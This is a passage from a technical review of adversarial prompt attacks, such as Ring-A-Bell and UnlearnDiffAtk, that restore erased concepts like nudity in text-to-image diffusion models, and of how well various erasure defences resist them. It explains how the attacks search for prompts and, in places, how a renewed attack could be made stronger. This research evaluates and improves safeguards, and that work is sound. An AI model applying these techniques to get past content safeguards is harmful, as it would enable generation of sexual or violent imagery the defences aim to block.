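Ring-A-Bell reached 53.30% against ESD in the same comparison, and on Forget-Me-Not it did no better than random tokens. Random tokens came within eight points of UnlearnDiffAtk on every model except ESD.

On 90 violence prompts the margins were smaller still. Ring-A-Bell beat random tokens by seven prompts on SLD-Max and three on SLD-Strong, and lost by one on SLD-Medium.

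Differences of a few points mean little here because some prompts seem to be missing from some runs. JPA's 67.16% can't be a share of 142 prompts, since 95 successes would give 66.90% and 96 would give 67.61%. Ring-A-Bell's 53.30% can't be a share of 142 either.

### How many tries did the random tokens get?

Ma and colleagues don't state how many sets of random tokens they tried for each prompt. If they tried one set and generated one picture, random tokens would account for nearly two thirds of Ring-A-Bell's gain on ESD, which would weaken the case that the concept direction matters. If they tried dozens of sets and counted a single success as enough, the random tokens' success rate would partly reflect the number of attempts.

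The random baseline has a reported attack time of about 29 minutes per prompt. Choosing seven random tokens takes almost no time and making a picture takes seconds, so most of that time was probably spent making and checking many pictures.

*To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), the source of the 142 prompts, introduced UnlearnDiffAtk and also tested random text against ESD. Random text was allowed 40 queries per prompt, to match the 40 optimisation steps of the paper's white-box attacks, which took 26 to 35 minutes per prompt. It succeeded on 57.75% of the prompts, compared with 20.42% for no attack, 69.71% for P4D and 76.05% for UnlearnDiffAtk. Ma and colleagues may well have run their baseline the same way.

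Forty tries can make a very weak attack look strong. In counts, ESD failed on 29 of the 142 prompts without an attack and on 82 with random text. So random text got through on 53 of the 113 prompts that ESD had handled correctly. If every try had the same independent chance p of success, then

1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 53/113

which gives p ≈ 0.016. Some prompts are much easier than others, so the true average for a single try would be higher than 1.6%, but it could still be far below 57.75%.

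Zhang and colleagues also kept the text fixed and changed only the random noise that generation starts from. This scored 14.01%, about a quarter of the random-text score. However, the random-text score apparently counts a prompt as a success if any try worked, whereas the noise score is the average share of tries that worked. By the any-try rule, changing the noise would have scored higher than 14%, perhaps much higher. Some of the effect of random text may therefore come simply from generating another picture.

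A third clue comes from the query-free attack by Zhuang and colleagues, which Ma and colleagues ran on the violence prompts. On SLD-Max it scored 18.89%, slightly below the 20.22% for no attack, while random tokens scored 83.33%. It would be very odd for an optimised suffix to do so much worse than a single random prefix. (Five characters may disturb a prompt less than seven tokens do, but that hardly explains a gap of 64 points.)

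So the random baseline probably had many tries and checked the target's pictures after each one. That would make it a query attack, although Ma and colleagues class it as black-box alongside JPA, which prepares its prompts without the target. On this reading, the results suggest that the direction helps, at least on ESD, where both JPA and Ring-A-Bell beat a baseline that could keep trying until something worked. A baseline with one random prefix and one picture per prompt would have settled the question with almost no extra work.

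### A random prefix and a random prompt

Adding random tokens in front of a prompt is a suitable control for JPA, which keeps the original prompt. Ring-A-Bell discards the prompt, so its control should be a string made entirely of random tokens.

*Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced P4D, reports two random baselines on ESD, with three images per prompt. One version of P4D builds a new prompt from N tokens, and another inserts a new token after every K tokens of the original prompt. The random baselines are called Random-N and Random-K, so they presumably use the same two layouts without optimisation.

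| Erased concept | Random-N | Random-K |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.95% | 14.13% |
| Cars | 4.68% | 22.71% |

The difference between the columns makes sense if the original prompt supplies the concept. Random tokens scattered through "a red car beside a lake" only need to move the embedding out of the region where the erasure works, because the prompt already mentions a car. A string of random tokens alone can produce a car only by luck, which presumably happens as often as it does because cars appear in so many street scenes.

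Zhang and colleagues' white-box results on everyday objects show how effective this kind of disturbance can be. They used the erased model to choose only three tokens, which they added to the front of prompts that named the object. Against ESD, success rose from 14% to 60% for churches, from 4% to 54% for parachutes and from 2% to 24% for garbage trucks. In their published examples, the added tokens have no obvious connection with the object.

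JPA could owe part of its success to the same effect, but Ring-A-Bell could not, because it keeps no original prompt to disturb. It scored 35.79% on ESD in the original experiment and 53.30% in the later one, far above the roughly 1% for random strings. The prompts, detectors and number of images differed, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap, so the search must be putting the concept into the string.

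That still doesn't prove the concept direction is responsible. The starting prompts from I2P tend to produce nudity without it, so a search aimed only at their embeddings might find gibberish prompts that also produce some nudity.

If the direction matters, its strength should matter too, at least at the low end. Ma and colleagues varied both the strength of JPA's direction, λ, and the length of the prefix against ESD:

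| Strength λ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 64.43 | 64.17 | 67.16 | 59.15 | 63.43 | 65.67 |

| Prefix length in tokens | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 22.48 | 36.43 | 49.61 | 67.16 | 58.13 | 58.19 |

Multiplying the strength by six made no clear difference, while going from one token to seven tripled the success rate. This may be because a short prefix can move a prompt only so far, and the target embedding is already out of reach at λ = 1. Or the extra tokens may help mainly by disturbing the prompt. A run at λ = 0 would help distinguish these explanations, because the search would then minimize the prefix's effect on the prompt's embedding. If the direction accounts for most of the attack's success, the success rate should fall close to the 10.56% measured without an attack.

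### Searching with a different encoder

Ma and colleagues also ran JPA's search with T5 and with BERT, an older encoder trained only on text, and used the resulting prompts to attack ESD. JPA succeeded 67.17% of the time with CLIP, 48.66% with T5 and 40.92% with BERT. They conclude that the attack works with any text encoder.

The generator receives only the finished string, which it encodes with CLIP, so a direction computed in T5 or BERT never reaches it. Any success must come from words or fragments that both encoders represent similarly, or from the general disturbance that odd text causes.

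The claim looks too strong given the 38.03% for random tokens. BERT's lead over random tokens is under three points, or about four prompts, and with 142 prompts the standard error of such a difference is nearly six points. T5's lead of about 11 points is suggestive, but only CLIP's lead of 29 points is clearly more than chance.

This comparison also depends on the number of tries. If the random baseline had 40 tries and the BERT version had one, the fair baseline would be much lower, and Ma and colleagues would be right that an encoder other than the target's helps a little. Either way, using the target's own encoder adds 18 points over T5 and 26 over BERT, on the same model and with the same kind of search. This is good evidence that where a prompt lands in the target's embedding space matters, and it fits the argument that Ring-A-Bell transfers because so many generators share one encoder.

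### The words nearest the direction

Looking up the words closest to a direction is another way to find out what it contains. For a car direction, "car" and "automobile" would ideally be near the top of the list.

Jiang and colleagues did this for nudity, computing the direction from the 50 prompt pairs that Ring-A-Bell's developers released, once with CLIP and once with T5. They then searched each encoder's vocabulary for the five closest words. In CLIP, all five were everyday words for nudity or partial undress. In T5, they were unrelated words such as "matter", "according" and "leader". They attribute the difference to CLIP representing individual words and T5 representing whole sentences, and use it to explain why Ring-A-Bell does badly on generators that encode prompts with T5.

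The CLIP result is expected, given how the direction is made. If the two sides of a pair differ mainly in one word, their embeddings should differ mainly by what that word contributes. But the result is only a ranking, and the concept's name could come first whether its cosine with ĉ was 0.80 or 0.99. In the linear example, that difference greatly changed how much of the direction survived.

The T5 result is harder to interpret. T5 produces a vector for each token but has no counterpart to CLIP's pooled vector, so comparing a sentence direction with a single word depends much more on how one combines the token vectors. A T5 direction could separate nude from clothed figures in full sentences and still have no sensible neighbours among isolated words. Ma and colleagues reached 48.66% with T5, which suggests the encoder is of some use here, although they used pairs of antonyms instead of sentences.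 The test also covers only one concept.

*Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) makes the nearest-word test part of an attack called BEAP. A language model writes ordinary English prompts, sends them to the erased generator and revises them according to scores for the resulting pictures, with up to 100 queries for each starting prompt. To give the language model hints, BEAP computes a concept direction from prompt pairs, using an encoder that need not be the target's, and supplies the words closest to that direction from a fixed list such as the Oxford 3000.

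They tested BEAP with and without the hints on 200 nudity prompts and five erasure methods. Both versions generally succeeded between 86% and 99% of the time, according to a detector not used in the search, so this attack works without the concept direction. But the scores were so close to 100% that the hints could raise them only a little, and any benefit would have to appear as fewer queries. The result is also little evidence about Ring-A-Bell, which has no pictures to learn from and depends entirely on its direction.

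### Hidden associations or plain vocabulary?

The nearest words suggest that the search may mostly add the concept's own vocabulary to the prompt. Hsu and colleagues instead describe the search as finding hidden links between text and concept.

In *Mind the Trojan Horse*, Chen, Dong and Xie (2025) studied images that an attacker could alter invisibly and leave online for other people to use as prompts. They also examined published prompts from five text-based attacks, including Ring-A-Bell and P4D, and concluded that text couldn't serve the same purpose because most of the prompts contained explicit concept words, garbled text or nonexistent words. They give no count for each attack, and the finding suited their case for studying images, but it is consistent with the trouble Hsu and colleagues had with hosted services.

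Chen and colleagues also examined prompts that looked innocent and found that many were easy to explain. For example, a prompt that names a painter known for nudes may well produce a nude. A word filter could miss that association, but people who know the painter's work would recognize it.

If Ring-A-Bell only repeated the concept's name, however, ESD should stop nearly all of its prompts, as it did when Lu and colleagues simply named an erased object or style. A success rate of 36% or more would need another explanation. Using several related words at once might explain it, since ESD had little effect on words more loosely related to the erased one in Li and colleagues' test.

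JPA provides more direct evidence that the obvious words aren't essential. Ma and colleagues barred about 50 sensitive words from its search, and the attack still reached 67% on ESD. But those words are a tiny part of CLIP's vocabulary, which also contains synonyms, foreign words and word fragments. They found that the search often produced emoji, some with everyday connotations that fit the concept. BEAP's language model was also instructed to avoid the main subject words, though it could use the target's pictures as feedback on which descriptions worked.

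Chen and colleagues describe generating images directly from Ring-A-Bell's nudity embedding, and report a nudity rate of 58.5% on unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 35.4% on ESD-u. If they skipped the prompt search, the embedding brought the concept back without any tokens, so the direction can have a substantial effect by itself. But elsewhere they describe the same figures simply as Ring-A-Bell's performance, so they may have used finished prompts.

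The two readings overlap. An erasure method trained on one word only partly covers many ordinary related words, and a search through CLIP's vocabulary could succeed by collecting them. The resulting prompt would exploit a real gap in the erasure and still be full of recognisable words. This combined reading fits the evidence best for ESD. Where erasure barely removed the concept, as with Forget-Me-Not on nudity, plain vocabulary is enough to explain the attack's success.

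### An experiment that would separate them

Cars would be a good test concept because detectors recognise them well and harmless starting prompts are easy to write. Experimenters could erase cars from several models that keep the original CLIP encoder, then start from prompts describing scenes without cars. Each method below would produce one string per scene without feedback, and each model would generate one picture from each string.

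| How the string is made | If the search finds hidden associations | If it mostly packs in vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Car direction, any token allowed | Many cars | Many cars |
| Car direction, car words barred | Still many cars | Few cars |
| Car words only, no search | Few cars | Many cars |
| Boat direction, random direction or η = 0 | Few cars | Few cars |

The last row is adapted from Shi and colleagues, who used similar controls for directions inside the denoiser. They tried a direction for the wrong concept and 16 random ones, scaled each to the length of the real direction, and kept the prompts, starting noise and detector the same. They ran the random directions at the strength that suited the real one, which could favour the real one slightly. Testing every direction at several strengths would be fairer.

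The first three kinds of string should also produce cars about equally often on the unprotected model. Otherwise one kind could do better simply because it carries more of the concept, as Ring-A-Bell's prompts did in the original experiment. Passing the goal embedding directly to the denoiser would show how well the direction works before the search turns it into text.

A second set of scenes that do mention a car would test for disturbance. Strings built from a random direction and strings built from the car direction would each be placed in front of these scenes. If the random strings brought cars back as often as the car strings, then any odd text would be enough to bring them back.

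Deciding which words to bar is the hardest part. A short list leaves in misspellings and foreign words, while a long one might also remove "road" and "garage", the kind of association the experiment is meant to detect. You can test the list by showing people the finished strings without the pictures and asking them to guess the concept. If they often guess "car" from strings that should contain no car words, the list was too short.

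The experiment would also need more prompts than these studies used. With 400 scenes, the standard error of a difference between two success rates near 40% is about 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a real gap of 10 points fairly reliably.

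## Re-tests on newer erasure methods

Researchers now routinely test new erasure methods with Ring-A-Bell prompts. They usually run the same fixed prompt set on every model instead of repeating the search, which makes the re-tests a convenient check on the argument from structure. If that argument is right, the prompts should fail more often against a changed text encoder than against a changed denoiser or changed guidance.

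In August 2026, Farashah and colleagues compared eleven protected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, including one protected by their own method, TEA. The table gives the attack success rate for nudity and two measures of how each method affects ordinary pictures. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of two sets of images, and a lower value means the sets are more alike. The CLIP score, multiplied here by 100, measures how well pictures match their prompts.

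| Method | Where it acts | Ring-A-Bell success (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | – | 98.13 | – | 31.45 |
| SLD-Strong | Guidance | 97.20 | 13.47 | 30.01 |
| SPM | Small adapters in the denoiser | 91.59 | 5.52 | 31.36 |
| SAFREE | Embedding | 76.64 | 11.00 | 31.15 |
| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 65.42 | 10.34 | 31.10 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 26.17 | 11.96 | 30.55 |
| UCE | Denoiser | 21.50 | 11.75 | 31.28 |
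| SalUn | Denoiser | 3.74 | 36.44 | 28.80 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 0.93 | 14.37 | 29.17 |
| DES | Text encoder | 0.93 | 14.08 | 30.48 |
| GLoCE | Adapters in the denoiser | 0.00 | 13.98 | 30.16 |
| TEA | Text encoder | 0.00 | 13.96 | 30.72 |

Every success rate here is a multiple of 1/107, so the set probably had 107 prompts. If so, TEA's lead over AdvUnlearn and DES is one picture. The unprotected model has no FID, which suggests that the other models' FIDs were computed against its pictures. In that case, FID measures how much ordinary pictures changed rather than how good they look.

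Most of these figures aren't new measurements. *Distorting Embedding Space for Safety* (Ahn and Jung, 2025), which introduced DES, reports the same success rates to two decimals for the unprotected model and all ten methods other than TEA, although its table is for Stable Diffusion 1.5 rather than 1.4. Two separate experiments are very unlikely to match exactly on eleven figures, so the two tables should count as one piece of evidence.

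### What resistance costs

A method can damage pictures without stopping the attack. SLD-Strong lowered the CLIP score more than UCE did, yet it stopped almost none of the attacks. UCE stopped most of them and did little damage to the pictures. However, the five methods that held Ring-A-Bell's success rate below 5% all have an FID of about 14 or more.

These two measures can also miss damage. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, repeated the comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two tests of whether a picture contains what its prompt describes. In TIFA, a vision-language model answers over 25,000 questions, such as whether there are three cars and whether they are red, about pictures generated from roughly 4,000 prompts. GenEval checks objects, colours and counts for 553 prompts. Higher scores are better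 on both. The paper computes FID against real photographs, so the unprotected model has an FID score too.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell success (%) | FID | TIFA | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 98.1 | 17.23 | 76.3 | 60.8 |
| SLD | 98.1 | 21.85 | 73.9 | 58.4 |
| SaFeR-CLIP | 73.8 | 32.31 | 60.7 | 39.5 |
| Safe-CLIP | 65.4 | 33.40 | 60.1 | 39.1 |
| RECE | 15.9 | 17.51 | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| MACE | 9.4 | 24.87 | 62.6 | 36.2 |
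| STEREO | 2.8 | 21.69 | 69.9 | 46.7 |
| DES | 2.8 | 16.23 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| SAGE | 2.8 | 15.93 | 75.4 | 59.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0 | 20.67 | 63.1 | 54.2 |

DES has a better FID than the unprotected model, but its TIFA score for food fell from 84.1 to 71.1. AdvUnlearn's score for counting fell from 63.6 to 44.5. Yousaf and colleagues link these losses to a shrinking embedding space. In their measurements, the average squared distance of harmless prompts' embeddings from their mean fell to 0.80 of its original value with DES and 0.72 with AdvUnlearn. If the embeddings of "two red cars" and "three blue cars" lie closer together, the denoiser has less information to distinguish the two prompts.

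Their own method, SAGE, trains the encoder as DES does but adds one penalty for shrinkage and another for changing which prompts are similar to each other. It recovered most of the lost TIFA score without letting more Ring-A-Bell prompts through, so much of DES's damage wasn't necessary for its resistance. TEA may cause similar undetected damage, since Farashah and colleagues measured its effect on general picture quality only with FID and CLIP scores.

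### Checking the structural predictions

Guidance-based defences did worst, roughly as one would expect from their structure, since a strong enough prompt can overpower them. The prompts worked on SLD-Strong almost as often as on the unprotected model. In the original experiment, Hsu and colleagues measured a success rate of only 61.05% for the same setting, so the newer prompt set probably carries the concept more strongly.

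SAFREE mostly failed to stop the attack, though it should have succeeded if its projection covered the useful part of the concept direction. The way it picks out suspicious tokens may be one reason. According to Ahn and Jung, SAFREE masks parts of the prompt and measures the distance between the masked embedding and the unsafe concepts. In "a red car beside a lake", masking "car" removes most of the car concept from the embedding. If nearly every token of an attack prompt carries some of the unsafe concept, masking one changes little, so none stands out.

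ESD and UCE, which edit the denoiser using a few phrases, still let through about a quarter and a fifth of the prompts, respectively. The argument from structure also implied that training against adversarial inputs would close such gaps, and the results from Yousaf and colleagues fit that. RECE and STEREO both target such inputs. RECE let through 15.9% of the prompts and STEREO 2.8%.

The results only partly support the prediction that methods changing the encoder would resist the attack. TEA, AdvUnlearn and DES change it and stopped nearly all the prompts, but Safe-CLIP and SaFeR-CLIP also change it and let most of them through. SalUn and GLoCE leave the encoder unchanged and resisted about as well as any method in the tables.

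**SalUn** uses gradients to find the denoiser weights most involved in a concept and fine-tunes mainly those. For nudity, this seems closer to destroying the concept than to steering generation away from it. When Ahn and Jung attacked nine models with Textual Inversion, the attack succeeded least often against SalUn, at 4.27%, compared with 25.66% for UCE and 35.13% for the unprotected model. SalUn also has by far the worst FID in Farashah and colleagues' table, which fits the earlier finding that more thorough methods do more harm.

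Resistance depends on the concept as well as the method. Zhang and colleagues, who developed AdvUnlearn, also tested SalUn on objects. Ordinary pictures stayed good after SalUn erased churches and parachutes, with FIDs of 17.38 and 18.87, but the white-box attack UnlearnDiffAtk brought those objects back 62% and 74% of the time. Erasing nudity left ordinary pictures worse, with an FID of 33.62, but the attack succeeded only 11.27% of the time. Strong resistance did not always come with worse pictures, since tench, a kind of fish, came back only 14% of the time at an FID of 17.97.

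**GLoCE** adds a small module to the denoiser for each erased concept, with a gate that opens when the image features resemble that concept. The gate therefore depends less on the prompt's wording than on the image forming in the denoiser. Ring-A-Bell's prompts carry the concept strongly, so they may open the gate more reliably than ordinary prompts. Ahn and Jung's results are consistent with this. GLoCE and ESD each left 105 detections of body parts on I2P, but the Ring-A-Bell rate was 0% for GLoCE and 26.17% for ESD.

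If that's right, an attacker should do better with a prompt that evokes the concept without opening the gate. UnlearnDiffAtk can search for such a prompt because it uses the protected denoiser, and it succeeded against GLoCE on 64.08% of its prompts.

GLoCE's zero may not extend to other concepts either. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Farashah and colleagues (2026) used it to erase individual flowers and dog breeds. Without any attack, a classifier still recognised the erased flower in 32% of pictures for alpine sea holly and 92% for camellia. For the two dog breeds, the figures were 28% and 84%. The researchers were presenting a competing method, and some of them also worked on TEA, but it is hard to explain differences this large by a slightly unfavourable setup.

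Safe-CLIP moves the embedding of an unsafe prompt towards that of a matched safe prompt, and SaFeR-CLIP moves it towards that of a nearby safe prompt. DES chooses a distant safe prompt instead, because Ahn and Jung assume that a larger move gives more protection. The attack success rates seem to support this assumption, but TEA is a counterexample. None of the Ring-A-Bell prompts worked on it, even though its safe prompts mostly describe much the same scenes as the unsafe ones.

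A simpler explanation is that Safe-CLIP never removed much nudity. On ordinary I2P prompts, its images had 404 detections of body parts, compared with 851 for the unprotected model. An encoder can change substantially and still keep many prompts' embeddings close enough to the originals that the denoiser generates the same content.

### How three methods change the encoder

**TEA** starts from 50 prompts that contain the concept, each with five harmless counterparts called anchor prompts. For cars, "a red car beside a lake" might go with "a bench beside a lake". A small second network, the discriminator, receives one row of an embedding at a time and estimates whether it came from a concept prompt. The encoder then trains in the opposite direction, so that the discriminator classifies rows from concept prompts as anchor rows. The encoder's loss is

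L = 0.5 · L_adv + 1.0 · L_pres

where L_adv is the discriminator's success at recognising concept rows, in a form suited to gradient training, and L_pres is the average cosine distance between the new and original rows of the anchor prompts. Without L_pres, the encoder could make the two kinds of prompt alike by ruining both. Training takes about five seconds on one GPU.

The discriminator examines every word of the prompt because the encoder also mixes information about a concept into the embeddings of other words. When Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) removed a concept word from the encoded prompt in *CE-SDWV*, Stable Diffusion still drew the concept, using the information left in the remaining embeddings.

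Farashah and colleagues tested this choice by training a version of TEA only on the rows of the concept words. They attacked it with fixed prompts from Ring-A-Bell, P4D, and MMA-Diffusion, which uses gradients to find prompts that closely match a chosen target prompt. Compared with the full version, attack success rose from 2.21% to 6.99% for P4D and from 1.20% to 28.30% for MMA-Diffusion, but stayed at 0% for Ring-A-Bell. Ring-A-Bell's rate was also 0% for all six combinations of loss weights they tried, while MMA-Diffusion's ranged from 0.50% to 11.20%. The Ring-A-Bell set is evidently too easy to distinguish a good encoder defence from a seriously flawed one.

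**AdvUnlearn** trains for 1,000 rounds. In each round, it puts a made-up token before the concept's name and adjusts the token's vector over 30 steps to bring the current model as close as possible to producing the concept again. It then updates the encoder with ESD's erasure loss on that prompt, plus a penalty for changing the noise predictions on harmless prompts such as "a photo of a car". Training takes about 15 hours.

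When Zhang and colleagues applied the same training to the denoiser instead of the encoder, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 64.79% of the time rather than 21.13%, with nearly equal FIDs. This is better evidence for training the encoder than the comparison between different methods, because only the trained component changed. Raising the weight of the penalty on harmless prompts from 0.1 to 0.7 made pictures match their prompts better, but it also raised the attack's success rate from 13.18% to 36.63%. Any single success rate for AdvUnlearn therefore depends on how much quality the developers chose to give up.

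**DES** gives each unsafe prompt a specific target. From a collection of safe prompts, the software picks the one whose embedding s* is least similar to the unsafe prompt's, and subtracts the concept from it:

t = s* − α · n / ‖n‖

Here n is the embedding of the concept's name and α sets how much to subtract. The encoder learns to move the unsafe prompt's embedding towards t and keep those of safe prompts near their original positions. Training also moves the embedding of the concept's name towards that of an empty prompt, so "car" would lose its meaning if cars were the erased concept.

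Ahn and Jung added that third part with Ring-A-Bell in mind, so that an attacker who extracts the concept gets something neutral. But Ring-A-Bell computes its direction from whole sentences rather than the concept's name alone, so the protection probably comes mostly from training the encoder on 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts.

### How separable the prompts remain

To measure how well a linear classifier could still separate concept prompts from anchor prompts, Farashah and colleagues trained one at each layer of the encoder on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. They repeated this for ten random splits and converted the test error ε into a distance:

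d = 2(1 − 2ε)

A classifier that is never wrong gives d = 2, one that is wrong a tenth of the time gives 1.6, and one that guesses gives 0.

In the original encoder, the two kinds of prompt were separable at every layer. TEA lowered the distance between them most in the last few layers. As a control, Farashah and colleagues compared concept prompts with unrelated photo captions. That distance stayed close to 2, so TEA hadn't made all prompts alike.

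DES reduced the distance between concept and anchor prompts less than TEA did, but it stopped all but one of the Ring-A-Bell prompts. Both results are possible because an encoder could send every car prompt to a distant region of the embedding space, where the prompts would be easy to identify but harmless as long as the denoiser didn't draw cars there. Low separability limits how often ordinary concept prompts succeed, through the H-divergence bound, but there are other ways to limit this. Separability also can't explain the small differences between the best methods' Ring-A-Bell scores.

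### Old prompts and a renewed search

A method that changes only the text encoder leaves the denoiser unchanged, so any embedding that produced a car before still produces one. The training changes only which prompts lead to those embeddings.

Ahn and Jung found direct signs of this. Before DES, the embeddings of adversarial prompts had a positive cosine similarity with the embedding of the concept's name, and afterwards it was negative. The old prompts' embeddings had moved, so their failure is expected. Testing a fixed prompt set can't show whether other strings now map to the old region.

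An attacker who has the modified encoder can rerun the search. Ahn and Jung did this and also ran UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses the denoiser as well. These are the success rates for nudity, in per cent:

| Method | Ring-A-Bell, fixed prompts | Ring-A-Bell, renewed search | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.17 | 26.17 | 60.56 |
| UCE | 21.50 | 21.50 | 67.61 |
| SalUn | 3.74 | 3.74 | 24.65 |
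| GLoCE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 64.08 |
| Safe-CLIP | 65.42 | 51.58 | 77.46 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.93 | 0.00 | 19.72 |
| DES | 0.93 | 0.00 | 18.31 |

The first two columns are identical for ESD, UCE, SalUn and GLoCE because these methods keep the original encoder, so a renewed search repeats the first one.

Against the three changed encoders, the renewed search did slightly or considerably worse than the old prompts. Part of the drop for Safe-CLIP may come from a different prompt set, since 51.58% is 49 out of 95 and can't be a share of 107. But an attacker with more information should never do worse, because they can still use the old prompts. The renewed search was evidently a weak attack, so the zeros for AdvUnlearn and DES are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem.

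The concept direction may weaken the attack on DES. If the attacker recomputes it with DES's encoder, the average difference could point away from the concept, because training has moved the unsafe prompts' embeddings close to targets with the concept subtracted. It would be better to compute the goal embedding with the original encoder, since the unchanged denoiser still draws the concept from it, and use the modified encoder only to search for a string that reaches that embedding. Ahn and Jung report one success rate for the renewed attack on each defence, so their results can't show how much the choice of encoder for the goal embedding matters.

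The UnlearnDiffAtk column suggests that such strings exist. The attack succeeded on 28 of 142 prompts against AdvUnlearn and on 26 against DES. Both methods resisted it far better than ESD or UCE did, so changing the encoder did more than invalidate old prompts, but some prompts can still produce the concept.

Farashah and colleagues also ran white-box versions of Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiffAtk for nudity, and all three attacks had their lowest success rate against TEA. They then erased ten celebrities at once and made 250 pictures from 50 new Ring-A-Bell prompts. A face classifier recognised the celebrity in 0.8% of the pictures for TEA, 1.2% for DES and none for AdvUnlearn. With UnlearnDiffAtk, the rates were 4%, 6% and 6% respectively, from only 50 pictures each.

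In the same test, Ring-A-Bell succeeded against UCE 8.4% of the time, while UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 76% of the time. UCE keeps the original encoder, so a changed encoder can't explain Ring-A-Bell's low success rate. For identities, at least, Ring-A-Bell seems to be a much weaker attack than UnlearnDiffAtk, so its failure against an erasure method is weak evidence that the method works.

### Where the figures disagree

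UCE resists Ring-A-Bell's prompts better than SAFREE does, but the order reverses on MMA-Diffusion's prompts, where Farashah and colleagues report attack success rates of 75.50% for UCE and 41.20% for SAFREE. The scoring is a more likely cause of the reversal than the different regions of embedding space that the two attacks reach.

In Ahn and Jung's earlier table, UCE scored 33.30% on MMA-Diffusion and SAFREE 41.20%, so there was no reversal. Farashah and colleagues scored the MMA-Diffusion prompts with the lower of their two detection thresholds. Their figures are higher than the earlier ones for the unprotected model, SPM, SLD-Strong, Safe-CLIP, UCE, ESD and DES, but identical to two decimals for SAFREE, GLoCE, SalUn and AdvUnlearn. If those last four figures came from the older table, the newer one compares UCE scored at the lower threshold with SAFREE scored under a stricter rule.

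Other disagreements involve the same method under what is nominally the same test:

| Measurement | Lower figure | Reported by | Higher figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, Ring-A-Bell | 26.17% | Farashah and colleagues | 53.30% | Ma and colleagues |
| SLD-Strong, Ring-A-Bell | 61.05% | Hsu and colleagues | 97.20% | Farashah and colleagues |
| SalUn, UnlearnDiffAtk | 11.27% | Zhang and colleagues | 24.65% | Ahn and Jung |
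| AdvUnlearn, Textual Inversion | 6.15% | Ahn and Jung | 39.44% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Safe-CLIP, FID | 17.49 | Ahn and Jung | 33.40 | Yousaf and colleagues |

Zhang and colleagues found SalUn more resistant to UnlearnDiffAtk than AdvUnlearn, while Ahn and Jung found the reverse. The Textual Inversion figures also differ, partly because Ahn and Jung's version of the attack was weak, succeeding only 35.13% of the time on an unprotected model.

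The gap in Safe-CLIP's FID is harder to explain. Both teams used 10,000 pictures, and their FIDs for the unprotected models were within a point of each other. They also report the same Ring-A-Bell success rate against Safe-CLIP, 65.4%, but disagree on whether the defence ruins ordinary pictures. Sample size can cause large differences in other comparisons, such as for TEA, where Farashah and colleagues report an FID of 13.96 from 5,000 pictures and 46.50 from 1,000.

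The success rates for DES and AdvUnlearn under Ring-A-Bell's fixed prompts also differ between teams, but only by one or two prompts. Ahn and Jung report 0.93% for both, while Yousaf and colleagues report 2.8% for DES and 0% for AdvUnlearn. Neither team's results are a good reason to prefer one method over the other.

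## Tests on generators with other text encoders

Most re-tests of Ring-A-Bell use versions of Stable Diffusion 1, where the target has either the attacker's own text encoder or a fine-tuned copy of it. If the shared encoder explains the transfer, the same prompts should do much worse on a generator with a different one. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, a family of models from Black Forest Labs, allow a partial test because they rely heavily on T5 but also keep the CLIP encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

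### How the newer generators use a prompt

| Generator | Text encoders | What the denoiser receives |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | One row per token from CLIP |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5-large | CLIP ViT-L/14, the larger CLIP ViT-bigG/14, and T5-XXL | Rows from all three, plus pooled CLIP vectors |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5-XXL | One row per token from T5, plus one pooled CLIP vector |

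The two encoders in FLUX.1 have very different jobs. According to Jiang and colleagues, the pooled CLIP vector joins the number for the current time step, and together they modulate (rescale and shift) the features inside the denoiser. The T5 rows carry the detail. FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention layers, so it puts the text rows and the image rows into one long sequence and computes attention across all of it:

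attention shares = softmax(QKᵀ), with Q = [Q_text, Q_image] and K = [K_text, K_image]

As in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a region of the image can match the key for "car", but that key now comes from T5. T5's array can have 256 rows of 4,096 numbers, nearly 18 times as many numbers as CLIP's 77 rows of 768.

The encoders also spread information differently. Farashah and colleagues explain that CLIP processes text from left to right, while in T5 every position attends to every other. In "a bench beside a red car", the T5 row for "bench" can carry information about the car, but the CLIP row can't because "car" comes later.

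Both generators use flow matching, in which the denoiser predicts a velocity along a straight path between noise and image instead of predicting the noise. This doesn't affect how a prompt becomes an embedding.

If Ring-A-Bell's prompts transferred only because of the shared encoder, they should work moderately well on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where part of the detailed input still comes from the attacker's encoder. They should have almost no effect on FLUX.1, where the attacker controls only a single vector of 768 numbers. Jiang and colleagues found that even optimising FLUX.1's CLIP embeddings had a negligible effect on the picture.

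### Two claims about T5

Jiang and colleagues argue that T5's sentence-level embeddings stop Ring-A-Bell from carrying over to FLUX.1, mainly on the strength of their nearest-word test.

That test measures whether an attacker can compute a useful concept direction in T5, not whether prompts found with CLIP work on a generator that uses T5. FLUX.1 receives such a prompt as ordinary text, which can lead the model to generate a car even if T5 has no clear direction for cars.

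The argument is also too strong as a claim about directions. FLUX.1 gets nearly all its information about the prompt through T5, and it draws a car when the prompt asks for one, so the T5 embeddings of prompts with and without a car must differ in a way the denoiser can use. Averaging might still capture that difference badly, since T5 spreads it over the whole sentence.

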